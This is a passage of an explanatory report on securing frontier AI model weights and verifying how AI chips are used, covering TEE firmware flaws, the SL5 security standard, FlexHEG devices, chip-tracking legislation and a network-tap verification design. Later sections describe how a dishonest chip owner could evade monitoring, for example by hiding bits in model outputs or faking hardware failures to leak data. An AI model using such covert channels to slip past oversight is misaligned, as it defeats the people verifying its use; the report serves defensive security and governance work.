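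The chip must then reject every binary that the vendor has not signed. AMD's processors failed to do this for microcode, a flaw with a severity score of 7.2 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2025). Even a perfect audit of AMD's microcode would not have protected a customer, because an attacker with administrator rights could load different microcode.

Aktas and colleagues warned that all of Intel's authenticated code modules run with the same privileges, so a flaw in any of them could compromise the one that loads TDX. A customer who audits only the TDX code therefore still relies on signed modules that Intel wrote for other purposes.

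The signature checks start in the boot ROM, where even correct code can fail. The 2021 power-supply attack on AMD's PSP depends on how the circuits behave under abnormal voltage, so reading the ROM's source would not have ruled it out. The customer also needs physical checks to confirm that nobody altered those circuits during manufacture.

### How much of this chain is open

The TDX module is the part of Intel's chain most open to inspection, and a customer can trace it from published source code to the hash in an attestation report. But microcode and MCHECK remain closed, so the customer still cannot verify that the platform beneath the module is configured safely.

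AMD's release is less useful for checking a particular server. After the 2022 review, Lagar-Cavilla and Cohen wrote in *Security through collaboration* that AMD was working toward open-source security firmware. AMD published the SEV part for one processor generation the next year but kept updating the firmware afterwards. Outsiders could therefore learn from the code how SEV-SNP worked, but not exactly what a current server was running. AMD's openSIL does not show this either, because it is part of the untrusted UEFI.

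Two other projects make hardware designs public. OpenTitan, which Google backs and the British non-profit lowRISC hosts, publishes the design of a security chip, including its digital circuits. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, publishes the design of a smaller block that manufacturers can build into a processor or GPU. The block gives the chip an identity, measures the firmware that starts on it and supports attestation. Both publish the boot ROM and the circuit design, which AMD and Intel keep closed in their own security processors.

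An open root of trust does not replace the firmware that isolates a CVM or guards GPU memory. A GPU with Caliptra could use code that outsiders have read to prove which version of NVIDIA's firmware it was running, but that firmware would still be closed. The customer also could not tell from the finished chip whether the factory had followed the published design. Outsiders could check most of the chain if a vendor combined an open root of trust with published, reproducible firmware, but none of TDX, SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's GPUs offers this combination today.

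### How AI tools change the work

In Google's second TDX review, the reviewers used the company's Gemini models to look for Spectre gadgets, pieces of code in which the processor runs ahead of a safety check and leaves traces of data it should not have read. They gave Gemini the source code and specification for each of 97 interface functions. The search took five hours and produced about 200 reports, nearly half of them duplicates.

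After three days of filtering, 16 gadgets remained. Intel had already fixed nine, and two would have been exploitable only on different hardware. The other five were new and led to three of the review's five official vulnerabilities. Frama-C, an established static analysis tool, flagged several possible memory errors in the same code, but all were false alarms.

Gemini was less efficient at finding memory corruption and mistakes in logic. Its reports often looked plausible, and experts took a long time to check them. Swidowski and colleagues could not fit all the code and specifications into the model's input, and Gemini sometimes misunderstood which memory the host was already allowed to read. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and models have improved a lot since, so a reviewer could probably do better today.

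This test used source code, so it does not establish how well an AI system would do with a firmware binary. A binary lacks the names and comments that explain what the code is for, although a decompiler can turn it back into rough source. AI tools should reduce the work of understanding that source. They cannot read an encrypted binary, such as Intel's MCHECK, unless someone first obtains the key or a decrypted copy.

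Being able to inspect the firmware would help both auditors and attackers. An auditor working with the vendor should find more flaws, because they have the source, the documentation and engineers who can confirm a finding. But an attacker needs only one flaw that works, and can buy a server to test it on. If both find the same flaw on the same day, the attacker can use it until the vendor has written a fix and operators have installed it. AMD took almost four months for the first Fabricked fix alone.

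For unencrypted binaries, this weakens the argument that keeping source code closed protects customers. The main obstacle to an attacker was the effort of reverse-engineering, which now takes less work. Vendors have the most to gain from searching their own source code first, since they can fix the flaws they find before anyone else knows about them.

### Defences that assume the firmware will fail

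A developer that cannot inspect the firmware can choose other defences according to the failures they would contain.

| Measure | Firmware failure it contains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded site with no outside connection | Flaws that require control of the host or physical access | Someone inside can use them |
| Cap on outbound data | Any failure that lets an attacker read the weights behind the cap | Keys are small enough to get out |
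| Weights split across identical machines | A failure confined to one machine | The same flaw works on all of them |
| Weights split across vendors | A flaw or backdoor in one vendor's chips | The part on those chips is exposed |
| Accelerator that does not trust the host | Failures of TDX, SEV-SNP and the processor's firmware | The accelerator's own firmware can fail |
| Refusing optional features | Some flaws in those features | Flaws elsewhere in the firmware |

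**Guarded sites.** *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the network used to develop and run the most sensitive models has no outside connection. The weights stay inside that network in "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building, where only tested and signed code may run. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Shielded racks weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

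Attacks such as BreakFAST would still work on the processors in such a building, but an attacker would first have to gain control of a hypervisor there. The site therefore limits who can exploit firmware flaws. It offers less protection against a backdoor that an employee can trigger, so the design also includes staff vetting and a limit on outgoing data.

**Limits on outbound data.** A hardware cap on outbound data works even if any of the firmware behind it has failed, as long as the device enforcing the cap is sound. The more data the model legitimately has to send out, the higher the cap must be and the less it protects the weights. Suppose the weights are 1 terabyte and each token takes 4 bytes. If an enclave may send out 1,000 tokens per second, a thief using the whole allowance would need almost eight years to extract a full copy. At a million tokens per second, it would take less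 than three days.

So a strict cap is much better suited to a model that works inside the developer's own company than to one that serves the public from a large site. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the weights being much larger than the necessary output. To save bandwidth, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. Larger transfers between enclaves would require encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

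**Splitting the weights.** A large model already runs on several GPUs, each of which may hold only some of its weights. A thief who breaks into only one machine gets a fragment. But the machines usually run the same firmware, so the thief can repeat a working attack on each of them. Dividing the layers between two vendors' chips would force the thief to defeat both to get the whole model. The developer would have to make its software work across both, and half of a valuable model might still be worth stealing.

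Using two vendors can also increase the risk, depending on the arrangement. Suppose each vendor's product has an independent 10% chance of containing a usable flaw. If both products handle the complete weights in plaintext, as a processor and a GPU normally do, the chance that at least one exposes them is 19%. If the weights are instead encrypted twice, using products from different vendors, an attacker needs flaws in both, and the chance falls to 1%. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices in a row, from different vendors, for links between buildings. Layered encryption works for data in transit, but it can't protect the weights while a chip is running the model, because the chip needs them unencrypted.

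The GPU or other accelerator could protect the weights without relying on the host's processor. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built by changing the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a chip for running AI models. The model and the user's data arrive encrypted, and the accelerator decrypts them only after removing the host's access to the relevant memory. It encrypts the results before restoring that access.

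The host still sends the accelerator its list of tasks and could add one that copies the weights out, so the accelerator checks the tasks and their programs before the model runs. With an input of about 2,000 tokens, the protection slowed inference by 0.91% on a model with 125 million parameters and by 0.028% on one with 8 billion.

If this design worked on the servers that run frontier models, the known attacks on SEV-SNP and TDX would no longer expose the weights. In the example with 10% risks, removing the processor from the trusted computing base would lower the chance of exposure from 19% to 10%. The remaining 10% would come from the accelerator, whose firmware the manufacturer still signs. That firmware is sizable, since the Ascend chip boots its own version of Linux. Dhar and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, and they tested the system only on models that fit in one accelerator's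 32 gigabytes of memory.

**Refusing optional features.** A developer can avoid some flaws before anyone finds them by rejecting machines that have certain optional features enabled. The TDX migration attack works only on a CVM that allows migration, and the attestation report shows whether it does. A key service that rejected CVMs allowing migration would have stopped the attack without an Intel update. It would not have protected against the related flaw in how the TDX module reads migration data, because an attacker can exploit that flaw with their own virtual machine.

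### What the SL5 standard asks of chip makers

The SL5 standard is a first draft, dated March 2026, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers, chip providers and data centre operators. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to prepare. This version covers only measures that developers must plan years ahead.

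Thiergart and colleagues want developers to write the following features into their contracts for accelerators:

- The chip has its own root of trust, with an identity from the factory, protected key storage and attestation.
- The accelerator decides which of its memory the host may access, and the host cannot override that decision.
- Accelerators authenticate one another and encrypt the data they exchange.
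- The computing cores and the memory resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted.
- The chip accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer and checks the signature on every other program it runs.

Current chips do not meet all of these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on a TEE in the host's processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. They also want protection against combinations of permitted operations that together leak the weights. One option is to check tasks as Ascend-CC does. Another, which a developer could do without the vendor's help, is to run only large, pre-combined programs that someone has verified.

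These contract features do not include access to firmware source, although RAND's list for the lower level SL4 includes a source code audit of all hardware in use. Requiring the manufacturer's signature blocks firmware from an attacker who controls the host, but not a backdoor that the manufacturer signs. A chip could also require the customer's signature, so that the manufacturer could not install new firmware without the customer's approval. The customer would still need some way to judge the firmware before signing it.

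The draft relies partly on testing for assurance. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, developers should test a sample to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. The published study of NVIDIA's H100 did not report the firmware test, so running it would add useful evidence. These tests can reveal protections that do not work, but they are unlikely to find a backdoor activated by a secret signal.

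The target is 2028 or 2029 because it takes years to develop chips, construct secure buildings and assemble a vetted workforce. Vendors must design security features into an accelerator before they send the design to the factory, so a developer that waits until the chip is on sale is too late to influence it. The Task Force wants developers to have all three ready so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

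The date also reflects when the Task Force expects developers to need the protection. Its main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research, and the draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. The Task Force thinks that, on the current path, such automation will probably arrive before SL5. According to a project description from MATS, a research training programme, the Task Force plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier developers because they will need the technology within one to two years. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

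## Hiding weights compared with verifying how compute is used

Governments could also use attestation to check what AI chips are doing. Several proposals for compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips it runs on, would have those chips produce signed evidence of how they are used. The party that operates the chips, called the prover, would pass this evidence to a verifier, such as a regulator or a rival state. A prover that breaks the rules has a motive to falsify the evidence, and it has physical access to the chips.

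Some rules already depend on such figures. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

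### What the chips would have to report

A verifier may want to know which workload ran, for example whether the model a developer deployed is the one that inspectors tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a TEE could prove this. The TEE computes a hash of the model's code and weights during the test and again during deployment, signing each hash with the chip's private key. The inspector then compares the two hashes. The inspector does not see the weights, and the developer does not see the test questions.

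Such a report covers only what ran inside the TEE. It remains valid even if the owner does other work outside the TEE or on other chips. To enforce a limit on training, the verifier needs evidence about everything the chips did. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the operator declares what its chips were doing and the verifier checks the declarations. The chip-hours left unexplained must be too few for a prohibited training run.

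A verifier may also want to know how much computation a chip performed. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power use. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest option, but also the weakest against a dishonest owner because they are accessible through firmware and NVIDIA designed them for debugging. Another design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which shuts down part of it when a licence runs out. At about 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for defences against voltage glitches and power analysis.

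Even an accurate count of operations may not show the size of a training run. Training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, so chips may perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a run that the developer correctly describes as 10²⁵. A developer could also hide a large run by splitting it into smaller ones. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could have been disguised as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations each.

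Finally, a verifier may want to know **where a chip is**. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but not nearer.

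The owner needs the chip's private key to get around this check. Someone with a copy of the key could have a computer near the landmark answer in place of a chip on another continent. Scher and Thiergart therefore identify protecting the key as the main security problem.

### How ready the technology is

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated them on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table gives the ratings for those most relevant here.

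| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Workload attestation with TEEs | Requires research and development | Frontier training uses far more chips than one TEE covers |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development | No working prototype |
| Location checks by signal delay, in software | Near-term | Protecting the chip's key |
| A separate monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure (FlexHEG) | Requires research and development | Resistance to tampering |
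| On-site inspection | Currently deployable | Labour and political access |

Part of the reasoning behind the first rating is out of date. Ansari cites an April 2025 source for the claim that GPU TEEs cannot span several GPUs, but NVIDIA's newer software lets a TEE span all eight H100s in a server. The rating still seems right, because frontier training runs use thousands of GPUs across many servers.

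TEEs also have to withstand the prover, which Scher and Thiergart assume is a leading state with physical access to the chips and billions of dollars to spend on deceiving the verifier. They judged existing chips "likely insecure" against such a prover, mainly because nobody appeared to have tested them rigorously enough. They expected more secure chips to take at least two more years. Attacks published since then, including those that forge attestation reports with an interposer, support their judgement.

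The same weakness affects inference monitoring. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing models after training and finds that 15 already have commercial technology behind them. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, because the state could subvert attestation or lie about which model it is serving. These ratings are largely one author's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

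Current TEEs are more useful to a domestic regulator than for verifying a treaty. A company that tampers with its chips risks prosecution, and the regulator can demand its records and question its staff. Ansari therefore rates TEE attestation a strong fit for domestic regulation but applicable only with caveats to a treaty.

### FlexHEG, an open processor beside the AI chip

The most ambitious proposal would add a second processor that both sides can inspect. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a device called a FlexHEG in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It would seal one or more AI chips and their memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with this second processor, called the "guarantee processor", which would sit between the chips and the outside world.

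The guarantee processor would monitor all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip and could sign claims about them. Many devices could combine their claims into a single statement, for example that a model's training took fewer than a certain number of operations. The verifier would not learn the exact number or anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the signing keys and could also burn out fuses on the AI chip to disable it permanently.

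Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, with a supply chain that all parties can monitor. This would largely answer the objection to closed firmware in the guarantee processor. But that processor would need to read some of the AI chip's internal state. If the chip's closed firmware supplied the information, the verifier would still have to trust the vendor for that information.

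A FlexHEG could also protect weights by encrypting them before they leave the enclosure, so that only specific other devices could decrypt them. Petrie and colleagues see today's confidential computing as a step in this direction, because demand for model security already funds some of the components.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), verification needs only an enclosure that shows evidence of tampering, as long as nobody can tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. A guarantee about future use needs a stronger enclosure, because the device has to disable the AI chip before an attacker gets past the controls. Keeping weights secret also requires the stronger kind, because evidence of tampering doesn't help once an attacker has copied the weights.

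*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) described FlexHEGs as "conceptual", and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version fitted around existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and install. Installers would first have to find those chips and get access to them. Building such functions into new AI chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough chips had them.

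### How the two jobs differ

Some proposals already use different tools to hide weights and to verify how compute is used. A table in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists TEEs as a countermeasure to model theft and chip-level attestation as a countermeasure to covert deployment of a model. Both tools depend on keys and firmware inside the chip, but the consequences of a failure differ.

| | Hiding weights | Verifying compute use |
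|---|---|---|
| Property needed | Secrecy | Truthful and complete reporting |
| Adversary | Thief, spy or dishonest server operator | The chip's owner |
| Who has the chip | The developer, a cloud provider or a customer | The suspect |
| How long protection must last | As long as the weights are valuable or dangerous | Until the verifier has checked the period in question |
| Chance to detect a failure | Often low, because copying leaves no trace in attestation | Higher, if the verifier has other evidence |
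| Chance to correct it | None for stolen weights | Good, if the verifier finds out early enough |

Verification's biggest disadvantage is that the prover has physical possession of the hardware. A developer protecting weights can put its servers in a guarded building, but a prover's own guards cannot be trusted to stop it from tampering with its servers. Verification therefore relies on TEEs to withstand physical attacks, which TEE makers exclude from their threat models.

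However, the verifier benefits from the number of chips an attacker would have to tamper with. Ansari argues that even a state would struggle to open and probe thousands of chips one by one, so governance hardware should meet the standard of nuclear inspections, which aim to ensure that tampering leaves evidence. But interposers are cheap, which makes cost less of an obstacle to tampering at this scale. At DDRop's price of $159 per device, equipping 1,250 servers with a total of 10,000 GPUs would cost about $200,000 in parts.

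But inspectors would have a good chance of finding tampering on that scale. If an owner has tampered with 1,000 of its 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 50 chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is over 99%. Inspectors would almost certainly miss a single altered chip, but nobody can train a frontier model on one chip. A thief, however, may need only one compromised machine to copy the whole model.

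Random inspection works only if tampering leaves a visible trace. An owner that controls the hypervisor could carry out an attack such as Staleus entirely in software, so an inspector looking at the server would see nothing unusual. The verifier would then need evidence from outside the chip, such as power readings, staff interviews or network taps.

A verifier that discovers a false report can investigate, require new firmware and inspect more often, but it has limited time to do so. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. If the verifier learns of the deception after two months, it can punish the owner, but the model already exists. The owner can copy it to chips that nobody is monitoring, so the violation can be as hard to undo as a theft of weights.

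The two jobs also depend on each other. A state is unlikely to accept verification that could expose its best models, so the equipment has to protect secrets as well as report compute use accurately. Limits on compute are less effective if thieves can take weights from a monitored site and run them elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart list weight protection among the measures governments would need to start early.

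### Twenty sites and one shared flaw

Shared firmware affects hiding weights and verifying compute use differently, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a developer keeps a full copy of its weights at each of 20 sites, and each site has an independent 2% chance of a breach per year. The chance that all 20 stay secure for a year is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 33%.

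Now suppose that the sites have no local weaknesses but all run the same firmware, and that an attacker has a 2% chance per year of finding and using a flaw in it. Such a flaw would expose all 20 sites at once, but the yearly chance of a theft would be only 2%. Theft from all 20 sites would be no worse for the developer than theft from one, because a thief gains nothing from extra copies of the weights.

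The same 20 sites could hold chip that a verifier monitors. A breach would then mean that the owner had falsified a site's reports. If the owner needed the chips at ten sites for a prohibited training run, at least ten sites would have to be breached in the same year. With an independent 2% risk at each site, the chance of that is less than two in a trillion. If the 2% risk comes from a flaw that all the sites share, the chance is 2%.

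| Outcome in one year | Local risks only | Local risks and a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least one theft of the weights | 33% | 35% |
| False reports from at least 3 sites | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| False reports from at least 10 sites | Almost zero | 2% |

The developer in this example would reduce its risk most by using fewer sites or guarding each one better, since the shared firmware adds less than two percentage points. For the verifier, the shared firmware accounts for most of the risk even if the owner needs only three sites.

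Buying from several vendors would make the weights easier to steal but make it harder for an owner to falsify compute reports across many sites. Suppose four vendors each supply five sites, and each vendor's firmware has an independent 2% chance of a usable flaw. Leaving local breaches aside, the chance of a theft rises from 2% with a single vendor to 7.8%, because a flaw in any of the four products exposes a full copy of the weights. The chance that ten sites report falsely falls from 2% to about 0.2%, because the owner would need flaws in at least two products.

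These figures understate the verifier's risk. Breaches by outside thieves may be roughly independent, but an owner that wants to cheat will try to defeat the monitoring at all its sites in the same year. The local risks would then rise together, even without a shared flaw. The verifier would have to consider how many sites the owner could tamper with before an inspector noticed, which the 2% figure does not measure.

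### When the chips come from a rival state

China's government does not regard NVIDIA as a neutral supplier, although a US developer that rents its GPUs may. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

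NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. Its security chief added that the chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because such features would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit. He distinguished hidden hardware controls from optional software that the user controls.

Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in NVIDIA's H20 chip, but the Chinese government could not confirm NVIDIA's denial by reading the firmware's source code. NVIDIA's commercial interest in keeping customers' trust is also less reassuring to a foreign government, because US law might one day require NVIDIA to act against that government's interests.

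Congress is close to requiring checks on where advanced AI chips go after export. The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version of it in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic on-site audits, so the department could choose a method that does not depend on the chip's own reports. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that an owner could move chips before a periodic audit, so inspections should be random or at very short notice.

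The chip industry has given different accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing.

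By early December 2026, the bill had not become law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. The defence bill would also include a ban of at least 18 months on sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrictions on exports of chip-making equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the text.

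On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialise in AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA gave no start date, and that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of these estimates at about 20 miles at best.

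An error of 20 miles hardly matters when checking whether a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China. The check may be secure enough to catch an ordinary smuggler, who would have to extract a key from each GPU or forge the server data to evade it. It is less likely to stop a state willing to attack the chips in a laboratory. The software is no longer optional for the affected cloud companies, which weakens NVIDIA's 2025 distinction between tools that users control and tools imposed on them.

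US export checks only need to satisfy the US government, whereas an agreement between the United States and China would need evidence that both accept. If China relied on NVIDIA's signed reports about American data centres, it would be trusting a company under US jurisdiction to vouch for US compliance. The United States would have the same problem with reports signed by Huawei about data centres in China. Reports from a rival's chips would be suspect too. Chinese operators could tamper with NVIDIA GPUs in their own data centres, and China would worry that the monitoring firmware was also spying on it.

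Giving the verifier power to switch chips off would deepen this distrust. Ansari expects many states to reject remote shutdown if one country controls it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could jointly set the rules a FlexHEG enforces, so that no single government could change them. The states would still have to agree on who manufactures the device and how each can check that the finished hardware matches the published design.

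## Verifying compute without a processor that both sides must trust

A verifier that distrusts the firmware in another country's AI chips can try to check their use from the outside, with power meters, staff reports and devices that record network traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how states could combine such methods to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, meaning the use of thousands of AI chips for several months.

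### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, divide the verifier's work into four tasks: checking that declared workloads ran as declared, that those workloads followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. The paper proposes six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | Evidence | What the verifier relies on |
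|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Signed records from the AI chips | The prover's chips and their firmware |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, servers or sites | Separate devices that both sides have vetted |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and similar readings | The sensors, and separate computers to analyse the data |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Enough people willing to speak |
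| Interviews | Inconsistent answers from staff | Staff being unable to lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Each state's own agencies |

Only the on-chip layer depends on the AI chip's own firmware. It also provides the clearest evidence of what the chip did, because the chip has direct access to the code and data, while the other layers provide only indirect evidence. But Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major industry effort, on-chip mechanisms will have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

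They want several layers of verification because a prover that intends to cheat will choose the task at which it is least likely to be caught. The layers can also protect one another. For example, a state that wants to tamper with chips needs people to find a flaw, alter the hardware or swap a design at the factory, and any of them might reveal it. Developing a large model can also involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. But a state could still confine a violation to a small, loyal team, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

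The layers are not fully independent, because both the taps and the sensors need trusted computers to analyse what they record. A flaw in those computers could undermine two layers at once. Baker and colleagues think the personnel layers could start soonest, and that a prover could probably get around the technical layers until research has advanced considerably.

### How the network-tap design works

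Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, worked out the network-tap layer in detail for data centres that serve a language model to outside customers. A "Secure Gateway Device" sits on every connection between the AI servers and the outside world, usually just behind the point where incoming traffic is decrypted. It works as follows:

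1. Before traffic arrives, the prover and the verifier each lock in a list of random values, then reveal the lists and combine them bit by bit. Neither side can choose the result, because it had to fix its own values before seeing the other's. This is called a coin-flip protocol.
2. The gateway uses these numbers to overwrite the parts of each packet's header that a sender can choose freely. Otherwise, someone could send one hidden bit per connection by choosing port 5000 or port 5001, which at 1,000 connections a second adds up to about 10 megabytes a day.
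3. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries much less information.
4. It computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over an optical fibre.
5. A passive splitter, which divides the light between two fibres, gives the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own records to confirm that nothing else is leaving.
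6. The prover stores the contents of the traffic. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover has to submit the matching data to a separate facility that replays the work.

The verifier's hash processor could still leak the prover's secrets by varying the timing of its signals. The prover therefore runs the hashes through a device that evens out the timing, and the verifier uses another splitter to check that this device has not changed the hashes. Since each side trusts its own processors and checks the other's, the splitters are the main parts that both must trust. They contain no software, and the simplest are two glass fibres fused together, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

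Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens are sent one after the other. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the prover submits both prompts and their outputs. The facility runs the model again, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the hashes match, the declared work could have produced the recorded traffic.

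Hashing also has to hide the answers from the verifier. If a hash covered just one token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the one that matches. Hashing longer stretches of text prevents this.

Storing the output should be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 GPUs would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

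### How many records the verifier has to check

If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of detecting misreporting that affects 0.1% of records. The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of records, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one.

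Rarer cheating is much harder to catch. If only 0.001% of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 3% chance of finding one. At a site that handles 17 billion requests a day, 0.001% is 170,000 requests. But repeating the 3,200 checks every day for 90 days would raise the chance to 94%.

The formula assumes that a check always exposes a false record. The verifier also needs honest records to pass, or it cannot tell whether a failure indicates a false record. If 0.1% of honest records failed because of technical errors, 3,200 checks would produce about three false alarms. A prover that falsified another 0.1% of records would cause about three more failures, which the verifier could easily attribute to chance after a single round.

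*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft of a broader system, proposes that the two sides test for typical errors and agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, but it does not specify that procedure. One reader objected that a cheater could hide among the false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. This is a serious problem when AI inspectors judge whether a customer's request was forbidden. It matters less for comparing hashes, if the replay is exact.

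### Making the replay exact

Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. A replay may therefore produce a different token from the original run. If the verifier tolerates such differences, a dishonest prover can hide information in them.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token can carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes the attacker controls every output, but it is by far the largest leak they found.

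A computation can be replayed exactly if the record includes everything that affects the rounding, such as the software version and which requests the chips processed together. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published code that makes inference with one of its large models reproducible bit for bit. A reader of Cankaya's draft argued that a single unpredictable component in the software would prevent an exact replay. The reader later withdrew this objection for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it.

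Cankaya agrees that training is a different problem and suggests verifying inference first, and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. The design is therefore least developed for training, the activity that limits on training compute are meant to control.

### What the taps would miss

The gateway records only traffic, so a prover could train a forbidden model inside the data centre, send nothing out, and leave no false record for the verifier to find. To catch this, the verifier would also need compute accounting based on power readings or further taps between the servers.

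Cankaya and colleagues say they aim to prevent the results of hidden work from leaving the site. If the leak through the model's outputs were closed, this would stop a prover from moving a secretly trained model to another site. It is less useful if the prover needs only short answers from the hidden model. A prover at a site with 200,000 GPUs could send out about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures at chosen moments, enough for a few short messages.

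The gateway must also be the only way for data to leave the site. The prover owns the building and could try to send signals by radio or through the power lines, or have someone carry out a storage device. The verifier would need to continuously monitor the people, cables and perimeter at every site.

Taps cannot find a data centre that the prover has not declared. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed, and relying on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to look for hidden sites. Chips sold before the tracking began would be harder to account for. When a reader of Cankaya's draft raised this problem, Cankaya called it very important but outside the draft's scope, and expected the solutions to be more political than technical.

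Nobody has built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical data centre link carries 100 gigabits a second. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, since stock exchanges already use fast network taps and other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. A small demonstration might cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. Skilled attackers would then need to test it, including by trying to get data past it physically.

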